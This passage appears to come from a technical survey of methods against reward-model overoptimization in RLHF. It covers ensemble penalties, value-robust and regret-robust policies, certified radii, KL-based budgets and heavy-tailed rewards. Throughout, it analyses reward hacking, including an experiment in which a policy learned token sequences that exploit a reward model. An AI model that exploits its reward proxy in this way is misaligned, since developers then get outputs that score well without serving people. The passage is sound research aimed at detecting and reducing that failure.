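$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\theta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\theta}\big].$$

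If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\theta$ and costs the adversary $\sigma^2/2\theta$. The *entropic effective reward* is therefore

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}.$$

The minus sign comes from the decision to guard against a bad case, not from uncertainty alone. A developer who wanted only the highest expected reward would use $\mu$. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same training problem gives a plus sign, which would favour responses whose rewards are uncertain.

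### Three ensemble rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that each rule is a special case or an approximation of the entropic effective reward. This reward approaches the mean as $\theta$ grows, which limits how much the adversary can change, and the minimum as $\theta$ approaches zero. The variance rule matches it exactly when rewards are normally distributed and $\lambda = 1/(2\theta)$.

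Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and two score it 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| $\theta$ | Entropic effective reward | Mean minus variance/$2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

The variance rule scores the response slightly too high at moderate $\theta$ and far too low at small $\theta$, where the score is lower than any of the ten models gave.

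The minimum rule also implies an uncertainty set larger than the ensemble itself. The adversary can pick a different model for each response, so five models and three responses give up to 125 combinations of scores, most of which match no single model. If the adversary had to pick one model for the whole policy, the objective would be less cautious and would encourage the policy to hedge between responses on which the models disagree.

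Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller proxies. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with these noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimization, while the minimum and variance rules did not. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced but did not eliminate overoptimization.

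### Should the KL weight set the variance penalty?

Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\theta$ equal to $\beta$, the KL weight the developer has already chosen, so that the variance penalty has no separate parameter to tune. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal, since $\beta$ limits changes to the policy and $\theta$ limits changes to the reward. Linking them makes some sense, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further, where it may need more protection from errors.

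The resulting penalty can be large, however. If the ensemble's scores for a response have a standard deviation of 0.2, the default subtracts 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 2.0 at $\beta = 0.01$. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best in best-of-$n$ sampling, whereas the default would give $\lambda = 50$ for their reinforcement learning runs, which used a KL weight of 0.01. Although the two methods differ, this hundredfold gap is a reason to test the default before relying on it.

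It also requires the variance to match the actual uncertainty. If an ensemble's standard deviation is half what it should be, the penalty is a quarter of the right size, and errors that all the models share add nothing to the variance. A tuned $\lambda$ can partly correct for this, but the default value cannot. To make the variance more accurate, Hahami and colleagues suggest training on graded preferences, which distinguish a 51 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one.

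Small ensembles estimate even their own variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error with $K$ models is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71 per cent for five models. A penalty that should be 0.2 would typically fall between 0.06 and 0.34. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take about 200 models. Optimisation probably makes this worse, because the policy will tend to favour responses whose variance the ensemble underestimates.

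### Does an explicit ball count the same caution twice?

With a KL penalty and a variance penalty together, the total charge for a response is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(y)}{2\theta} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL penalty and the ensemble variance overlap when the reward models disagree most about responses that are rare under the reference policy. But the variance can differ between two equally rare responses, and the KL penalty rises as the policy produces one of them more often, even if the reward models agree about it.

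The three-response example shows how adding the total-error budget $d$ from the introduction to a KL penalty can do harm. The table again uses a uniform reference policy.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Budget $d$ | Policy (A, B, C) | Reward if the scores are right | Reward if A is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 88%, 12%, 0% | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 53%, 36%, 11% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.90 | **0.55** |
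| 0.5 | 0.5 | 42%, 42%, 17% | 0.78 | 0.49 |

If the developer adds the budget but keeps $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy does worse in both cases than it would with $\beta = 0.1$. The budget already protects against an error in A, and the larger KL weight mainly moves probability to C. The larger KL weight would help more if both A and B were overrated.

Coste and colleagues found a similar overlap in training with noisy labels. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a KL weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With an ensemble and the minimum or variance rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of performance. The ensemble replaced most of the KL penalty but not all of it. These were small models, so the factor of 20 may not apply elsewhere. Still, a developer who adds an explicit uncertainty set should retune $\beta$, likely to a lower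 value.

Wang and colleagues would rely on the explicit correction to handle reward errors. They call the KL penalty a last-resort hedge and point out that some recent large training runs do without one. One of their examples used rewards calculated by fixed rules, so it is weak evidence that a learned reward would be safe without the penalty. The penalty also helps the policy keep useful abilities from earlier training, which an uncertainty set around the reward does not do.

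Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, combine an ensemble with a KL penalty in a way that counts the penalty only once. They divide the preference data into separate parts and train a policy $\pi_\ell$ on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. For each response, they take the lowest of the implied rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\ell/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, after estimating and removing the constant for each prompt, and apply a KL penalty with the same $\beta$. The reference policy then cancels out, and apart from the constants the final policy is

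$$\pi(y) \propto \min_\ell \pi_\ell(y).$$

Suppose one policy chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, while another chooses A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. The minimums are 20 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Rescaling them to sum to one gives a final policy that chooses A a third of the time and B two thirds.

The number of policies acts as the radius here. More policies make the minimum lower, but each has less data to learn from. In the theoretical analysis, which assumes finite sets of prompts and responses, the best number is the smallest that guarantees enough pessimism. In practice, Barla and colleagues tune this number, and it affects performance more than their other main parameter. Their method consistently outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well at 34 billion. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they do not assume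 that the reference policy generated the labelled responses. That assumption is often false when developers train a small model on responses from larger ones.

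## Why does guarding against the worst reward become overcautious, and what reduces it?

A value-robust policy becomes overcautious because it maximizes the lowest reward it could receive, which means guarding even against errors that would hurt every alternative just as much. Judging policies by regret keeps more of the proxy's ranking. In one experiment, the full version of the regret-based method beat ordinary training, while value-robust training did much worse than no protection. Several other remedies amount to using a smaller uncertainty set, or a different one for each response.

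### Equal shares

In the three-response example, with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 for A, B and C, every value-robust policy gave equal probability to the responses it used. Wang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of responses. When the adversary has a total budget of $d$, the value-robust policy gives probability $1/k$ to each of the $k$ responses with the highest proxy rewards. The proxy's ranking therefore determines which responses are included, but has no effect on how probability is divided among them.

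The penalty, $d \cdot \max_y \pi(y)$, causes overcaution because it depends only on the largest probability. Suppose response A is more likely than response B and has a proxy reward 0.2 higher. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B then reduces the penalty by $0.01d$ and the expected proxy reward by 0.002. If $d$ is above 0.2, the penalty falls by more than the reward, so the objective keeps improving until A and B are equally likely. During training, the penalty subtracts $d$ from the reward of whichever response is currently most likely, which is often one the proxy has correctly ranked first.

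If the radius is large enough, the policy gives every response the same probability. For a language model, that means every possible string of words, almost all of them nonsense. Real training stops far short of this, but a larger radius moves the policy closer to it.

### Measuring regret instead

A regret-robust policy solves

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{U}_d} \Big[ \max_{\beta} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\beta}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \Big],$$

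where $\beta$ is the policy one would have chosen had one known $r$. The adversary now looks for a reward under which the policy falls far short of the best alternative. Wang and colleagues show that it can do this by spending the whole budget on raising the reward of one response that the policy gives too rarely. The worst-case regret is then

$$d + \max_i \big(\hat r_i - d\,\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

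With $d = 0.5$, a policy that always chooses A has a worst-case regret of 0.30, which occurs when B is really worth 1.3. The value-robust policy, which splits evenly between A and B, has a worst-case regret of 0.35, which occurs when A is really worth 1.5 and the split earns 1.15. By this measure, it is worse than not hedging. Choosing A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent reduces the worst-case regret to 0.21.

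Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that maximising reward and minimising regret are the same in most of reinforcement learning and differ only when one plans for the worst case. Suppose one response has a reward between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.8. The value-robust choice is the first, because its lower limit is higher. Either response alone could fall 0.4 short of the other, but choosing between them with equal probability halves the worst-case regret to 0.2.

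Adding the same constant to every reward does not change regret, so the regret-robust answer also does not depend on the arbitrary choice of baseline, which could change the value-robust answer.

### Water-filling

To maximize regret, the adversary attacks the response with the highest *uncovered reward*, which is $\hat r_i - d\,\pi_i$ for response $i$. The policy can lower this value by giving that response more probability.

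Start with A alone at $d = 0.5$. The uncovered rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, so B is the most exposed. Moving probability from A to B lowers B's figure and raises A's, and they meet at 0.65 when B has 30 per cent. C's figure is still only 0.2, so C gets nothing. In general, every response except the top one receives

$$\pi_i = \frac{\max(\hat r_i - t,\, 0)}{d},$$

and the top response gets the rest. Wang and colleagues call this a *water-filling* rule, with $t$ as the water level. The level falls as the budget grows, and responses join one by one as it drops below their proxy rewards. If covering more responses would lose more proxy reward than it saves in regret, the level stays higher and the top response keeps the leftover probability.

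| Budget | Criterion | Policy (A, B, C) | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret | Reward if the scores are right | Reward if A is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Value | 50%, 50%, 0% | **0.65** | 0.35 | 0.90 | **0.55** |
| 0.5 | Regret | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.59 | **0.21** | **0.94** | 0.45 |
| 2 | Value | 33%, 33%, 33% | **0.00** | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Regret | 50%, 40%, 10% | −0.16 | **1.16** | **0.84** | **0.49** |

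The regret-robust policy adds B at a budget of 0.2 and C at 1.4, the same values as before, but its shares change gradually. Just above 0.2, it gives B only a tiny share, whereas the value-robust policy jumps from A alone to an even split between A and B. An error in choosing the radius therefore does less damage under the regret-robust policy, though it still does some, because that policy also approaches equal shares as the budget grows. At $d = 10$ the shares are 37, 35 and 29 per cent.

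The rule also applies when every reward may be wrong by up to the same amount, a case in which the value-robust policy did not hedge. Wang and colleagues show that an allowance of $d$ for each response gives the same regret-robust policy as a total budget of $2d$. An allowance of 0.25 per response therefore gives the 70–30 split.

### When the ranking is right

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards, whatever their sizes, rank the responses in the same order as the proxy does, the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust policy with the same budget. They do this by showing that the regret-robust policy gives at least as much probability to the top response, to the top two together, and so on down the list. At $d = 2$, it gives 50 per cent to the top response and 90 per cent to the top two, while the value-robust policy gives them 33 and 67 per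 cent.

But this theorem applies when the proxy ranks the responses correctly, which is when a policy least needs protection. Always choosing the top response then does better than either kind of hedging. Overoptimization becomes serious when the proxy ranks a bad response above a good one, as when A is worth 0.3. In the table, the regret-robust policy then does worse at $d = 0.5$ and better at $d = 2$. At the smaller budget, the even split does better exactly when A is worth less than B.

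### The main experiment

To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The regret correction becomes a bonus of $d$ for the response with the highest uncovered reward. A sample of 16 may not include that response, so the full method shares the bonus among the sampled responses. It also lets the budget grow as the policy drifts.

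The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proxy had 184 million parameters and agreed with a separate gold evaluator on 85.7 per cent of 5,000 response pairs. No method used a KL penalty. The table gives each method's best gold reward during training, measured as a gain over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that estimates the average reward with a second network. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the training data, and InfoRM penalises responses with unusual internal features.

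| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, full method | **1.43** | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret-robust, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
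| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Value-robust training came last, with a score of 0.79. With a radius of zero it is ordinary GRPO, so with a well-chosen radius it should do about as well as GRPO or better. The result suggests that the radius was much too large for this method or that the implementation was poor. The default fixed budget of 40 allows an average of 2.5 points for each of the 16 sampled responses, and 2.5 points is about as large as the whole rise in proxy reward. Wang and colleagues gave both robust methods the same budget information but describe searching over budgets only for the regret-robust one.

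The peaks were also chosen using the gold evaluator, and a developer without one would not know when to stop. Wang and colleagues note that every method can deteriorate if the policy drifts too far. The comparison with the ensembles is also imperfect, because they used five different small reward models instead of the main proxy.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The simpler regret-robust version, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than GRPO. In the full method, the published formula nearly eliminates the bonus for the whole group if one sampled response is a million times less likely than the others, which can easily happen with long texts. Wang and colleagues do not report how large the bonus was.

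The benefit also depended on the proxy's quality. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold evaluator on 95.2 per cent of pairs, the methods ended with similar results. With a weaker proxy that agreed on 73.6 per cent, overoptimization was more severe and the results differed more between methods.

### Mixing the nominal and the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, keep the worst-case reward but give it only part of the weight. They maximise

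$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] + (1-\lambda)\min_{r\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r],$$

along with the usual KL penalty. They argue that the worst case alone gives mediocre results everywhere, and that it relies on an accurate description of the uncertainty, which is hard to get for language models.

This objective is equivalent to using a smaller uncertainty set, which makes the weight $\lambda$ another way to choose the radius. Because expected reward is linear in $r$, the result is the same as moving every reward in the set a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the nominal one and then guarding against the worst of them. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.5 with $\lambda = 0.4$ is equivalent to a budget of 0.3.

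Yan and colleagues ran one of the few sweeps over the size of the set, testing six values of the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a reward model with five output heads, each of which gives a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The most confident head provides the nominal reward. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on a range of benchmarks was 1.0 per cent higher than with ordinary training at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 1.4 per cent higher at 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.4 and 2.0 per cent. The best results came from shrinking the set to between 40 and 60 per cent of its full size, but the differences are small and the benchmarks measure general abilities rather than what people prefer.

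They also found that training on the lowest of the five scores did better than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Their explanation is that a prompt usually has many good answers, so underrating one of them does little harm, whereas overrating a bad answer can misdirect the whole policy. They also replaced the scores with random noise, and the minimum of five random scores did less damage than a single one. That is a weak argument for the minimum, because the mean reduces noise more. With normally distributed noise, the minimum of five scores has a standard deviation a third lower than that of a single score, while the mean's is more than half lower.

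### Fixing a target

A developer could instead decide what reward would be good enough and look for the policy that can tolerate the largest error while still guaranteeing that reward. This approach, called *robust satisficing*, resembles how control engineers use margins.

Suppose a reward of 0.6 is good enough. A alone guarantees it for budgets up to 0.4, the even split between A and B up to 0.6, and the three-way split only up to 0.2, so the even split is best. With a target of 0.9, A alone is best and guarantees the target for budgets up to 0.1. With a target of 0.1, the three-way split is best and guarantees it up to 1.7.

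These are the same policies that the value-robust method produces, so they have the same faults, including the equal shares. But a developer may find it easier to name an acceptable reward than a plausible error. The result also shows how much error the policy can withstand, which the developer can compare with what is known about the reward model. Learned rewards have no natural zero, so the target has to be relative to something, such as the reference policy's average reward.

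### A separate radius for each response

In GRPO, an error is serious when it puts a response on the wrong side of the group's average. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues calculate how much the reward model would have to change for that to happen (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

As in the confidence ellipsoid, the reward is linear in a response's features $h$, written here as $w\cdot h$ with weights $w$. The *advantage* of response $j$ is its reward minus the group's average, $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that can reverse its sign is therefore

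$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

which Ono and colleagues call the certified radius. They then let a separate adversary attack each response with a budget of $\epsilon$, which multiplies its advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$.

For example, suppose A is unusually long, C is unusually short and B is close to average. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.25$.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average features | Certified radius | Adjusted advantage |
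|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| C | −0.47 | 1.51 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

A has the highest score, but a small change in the weights would put it below average, so training now slightly discourages it. B is above average by less, but it would take a larger change to put it below, so training still reinforces it. A single adversary for the whole policy would not make this distinction. Ono and colleagues show that such an adversary adds a penalty of $\epsilon$ times the length of the policy's average feature vector, which does not reflect how easily a change in the weights could move a particular response from one side of the average to the other.

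They tested the method on summarising posts and following instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a gold model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. The shared worst case is AdvPO, an earlier method that guards against one pessimistic reward for all responses and uses the reward model's training data to decide where errors are likely.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | No protection | Shared worst case | BSPO | Separate radii |
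|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16 | 21 | 47 | 40 | **60** |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27 | 67 | 58 | **78** | 66 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25 | 64 | 69 | 50 | **72** |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36 | 90 | 90 | 63 | **91** |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 38 | 27 | 36 | 31 | **49** |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 48 | 42 | 49 | 44 | **51** |

These results are from the end of training, so they do not depend on knowing when to stop. Separate radii did best in five of the six cases. In the sixth, BSPO did much better than separate radii, and no protection did about as well as separate radii. The shared worst case was clearly worse than no protection only once, which suggests that value-robust training can avoid doing harm if its uncertainty set reflects where the reward model has little data. Several of the results for the shared worst case and BSPO come from a single run, and Ono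 and colleagues used the gold model to tune every method.

They set $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of the responses in each batch have a certified radius below it, and training goes against the reward model's ratings of those responses. The share was 40 per cent in their tests of different group sizes. It would be the same for a perfect reward model, so $\epsilon$ has little to do with how wrong the reward model is. In practice, however, more preference data narrowed the method's advantage over ordinary training but did not make it perform worse.

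The method also addresses only errors in the sign of the advantage, and it still needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the KL weight to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without their correction.

### Averaging over plausible rewards

A developer who can assign probabilities to the possible rewards could maximise their average instead of the worst case. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots that must learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

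The paper illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A cautious agent always plays it. An agent that averages over the possibilities tries the second machine a few times and then stays with whichever pays better. This agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second machine is better.

Across 33 datasets, averaging was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Its mean scores were also below those of the best cautious method in all four groups of tasks. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty for uncertainty to their own method, a small penalty made little difference on average in the largest group, and a large one lowered the average score from 80 to 57. But the effect varied,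 and on one task a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

The agent with the slot machines benefits because it sees the payouts and can adjust its choices, whereas a language model trained against a fixed reward model gets no such feedback. For a single response, averaging over plausible rewards means choosing the response with the highest mean reward, so it gives no reason to hedge. If A is worth either 1.0 or 0.3, the policy should switch entirely to B once the chance of 0.3 exceeds 29 per cent. The developer then has to supply that probability instead of a radius, and an ensemble whose members share the labellers' preference for length would estimate the probability as close to zero.

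### When a floor matters more

Worst-case value is the better criterion when a very bad outcome matters more than a missed opportunity. Suppose a direct answer to a user's medical question is worth 4 if it is right and −5 if it is wrong, and referring the user to a pharmacist is worth 0. The value-robust policy always refers. The regret-robust policy answers directly 44 per cent of the time, because it treats a missed benefit of 4 much like a harm of 5. If the direct answer is wrong, that policy's expected reward is −2.2.

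Choosing the response with the highest lower limit also needs good data only on the best responses, as in the earlier method for best-of-$n$ sampling. If the best response's true value is 0.9 and its lower limit is 0.8, the loss is at most 0.1, by Jiang and Xie's argument. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) similarly argues that planning for the worst when several agents interact secures a baseline if the model is wrong.

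For a language model, the natural floor is the performance of the reference policy. A developer can guard against the worst-case change from it:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{U}_d} \Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(y)]\Big].$$

The reference policy scores zero here, so the solution is never worse than the reference policy under any reward in the set. As with regret, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy, a budget of 0.5 gives A two thirds of the probability and B one third, which is close to the regret-robust answer. This guarantees an improvement of at least 0.1. With a budget above 0.8, the best choice is to keep the reference policy. A radius that is too large then wastes the training, but it does not push the model towards responses that the reference policy would rarely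 give.

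## When does the true reward lie outside the set?

A set that contains the true reward at the start of training may no longer contain it at the end, because developers measure the proxy's errors on responses from the reference policy and training then makes other responses common. They can increase the set's radius as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but this fails if the proxy makes enormous errors on a few responses, and it cannot correct an error that never appears in the measurements.

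### Errors change as the policy drifts

Suppose a reward model overrates long responses by 0.7 and misjudges all others by 0.05. If the reference policy gives long responses 2 per cent of the time, the average error is 0.06. If training then raises that share to 60 per cent, the average error becomes 0.44, even though the reward model hasn't changed. A radius that allows for an average error of 0.1 is now far too small.

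Measuring errors before training can also miss the problem altogether. A sample of 100 reference responses has a 13 per cent chance of containing no long ones, in which case the measured average error would be 0.05.

Developers can at least observe the drift, and the earlier guarantee for the KL penalty turns it into a limit on the average error. Let $h(y) = |\hat r(y) - r(y)|$ be the error on response $y$. Putting $\hat r - h$ in place of the true reward in that guarantee, and $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, gives a form of the Donsker–Varadhan bound for any $\lambda > 0$:

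$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 1.68. The bound is 0.92 at $\lambda = 2$, 0.44 at $\lambda = 6.6$ and 0.59 at $\lambda = 20$. The bound at $\lambda = 6.6$ equals the actual error because training moved probability exactly where the errors were. Like the KL penalty, the bound does not depend on whether the drift is harmful. A policy that drifted just as far towards more formal responses, without making them longer, would have the same bound, but its average error would still be 0.06.

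### A budget that grows with drift

Wang and colleagues use the bound to set the budget $d$ for their regret-robust method. They treat the term with the logarithm as a constant, since it depends only on the reference policy, and replace $1/\lambda$ with a coefficient $\alpha$ that they tune:

$$d = d_0 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This step is a heuristic. The bound limits the policy's average error, whereas $d$ limits the total error over all the responses to a prompt. The formula also keeps $\lambda$ fixed, although the best $\lambda$ depends on the drift. If the errors on reference responses have tails like those of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the best $\lambda$ each time gives

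$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

If the drift quadruples, the allowance above $\mu$ then doubles, whereas under the linear rule it also quadruples. However, there is some evidence for a linear rule. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling, the term that eventually lowers the gold reward is proportional to the KL divergence.

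Wang and colleagues recommend a pilot test to find the base budget $d_0$. A developer generates responses from the initial policy, scores them with both the proxy and a stronger gold model, and adds up the differences for each prompt. The developer then chooses the remaining settings, including $\alpha$, by trying several values and keeping those that give the highest gold reward on held-out prompts.

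Wang and colleagues' reported runs with a growing budget were simpler. They set the budget to $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, averaged over the last 20 updates, with no base budget or upper limit, so the pilot measurement did not affect these runs. They tried $\alpha$ = 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, each with four settings for how widely to share the bonus among the sampled responses, and chose $\alpha = 10$. This was the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

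They also tested fixed budgets of 10, 20 and 40, and found that a growing budget worked better. But the growing budget was also much larger. With $\alpha = 10$, it passes 40 once the KL divergence exceeds 4. At a divergence of 32, where the full method earned its highest gold reward, the budget would be more than 300, if the divergence is measured over whole responses, as in their formula. They did not test a fixed budget that large, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the growing budget worked better because it grew or just because it was larger.

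The chosen coefficient also seems far too large to describe the proxy's errors. At each method's best point, the proxy gain exceeded the gold gain by 1.1 to 2.0 points, or 0.03 to 0.05 points per unit of KL divergence. Over a group of 16 responses, the latter gap totals 0.5 to 0.9, close to the smallest coefficient tested. This comparison is rough because the two models score on different scales and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The published formula can also make the bonus much smaller than the budget. Still, $\alpha = 10$ is more than ten times this estimate, so it is better seen as a tuning parameter than as a measurement of reward error.

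### When the gold model tunes and judges

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues relied on the gold model to label the 20,000 pairs of responses they used to improve the proxy, to help choose settings, and to score the final policies. The gold model therefore influenced the result, even though they kept it out of the policy updates.

Picking the best of many settings by gold reward partly selects for luck, so the reported gain of 1.43 is probably somewhat too high. Scoring the chosen settings on fresh prompts would remove that effect, but checking the gold model itself would require a separate set of human judgements. The method's budget is tuned for errors relative to the gold model. If the gold model overrates confident answers, for example, and the proxy learns this from the labels, the two models agree and the error does not appear in the experiment.

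Choosing $\alpha$ by this method also requires a gold model, and a developer who has one might do better to train on more of its labels. The runs with different proxies support this. Training the small proxy on gold labels raised its agreement with the gold model from 73.6 to 85.7 per cent and made overoptimization less severe. With the larger proxy, which had 95.2 per cent agreement, the choice of method hardly mattered.

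We would expect this pattern if the regret-robust method corrects proxy errors, because a better proxy leaves less to correct. A stronger test would be whether the best $\alpha$ falls as the proxy improves. The share of pairs on which proxy and gold disagree falls from 26.4 to 4.8 per cent, so the best $\alpha$ should fall too if it measures reward error. Wang and colleagues do not report the best $\alpha$ for each proxy.

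### Heavy tails

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is useful only if the average of $e^{\lambda h}$ is finite for some $\lambda > 0$. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential, this average is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$. The bound is then infinite too, so it doesn't limit the error even when the policy has barely drifted.

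Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen and is not just a weakness of the bound. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error, and the policy's true reward is about the same as the reference policy's.

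They construct such a policy by choosing a threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scores above it to $c/t$, which raises the average score by at least about $c$. The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of a larger error | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
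|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

The average error rises by about 15 in every row for the heavy tail and by about 10 for the exponential tail. The KL divergence needed for this rise shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail, because extreme errors are common enough that making them slightly more common takes little drift. It stays near 10 with the exponential tail. The chi-squared divergence grows in the heavy-tailed case, which is another argument for the combined penalty that Huang and colleagues proposed.

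Training with a KL penalty won't necessarily find one of these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that other kinds of policies also score highly, and that which one results depends on how training proceeds. Limiting rewards to a fixed range rules these policies out. But if the true reward has rare, very large values, as a trading program's profits do, a limit makes the policy ignore the outcomes that matter most.

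In 2024, the evidence suggested that reward models did not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 but gain less than 0.03 points. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

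Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also found that common reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising each score to a power between 6 and 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With a power of 8, for example, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

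In another test, they trained a policy to search for sequences of tokens that exploit a reward model, which scored the response without seeing the prompt. Large outliers appeared in the reward even though they had not altered the scores. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward again rose and then fell. This suggests that ordinary responses may be a poor guide to the size of the errors a policy finds once it learns to exploit the reward model, though passing raw tokens without a prompt made exploitation easier than in normal training.

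Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one based on the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha > 1$ (not the coefficient in the budget):

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

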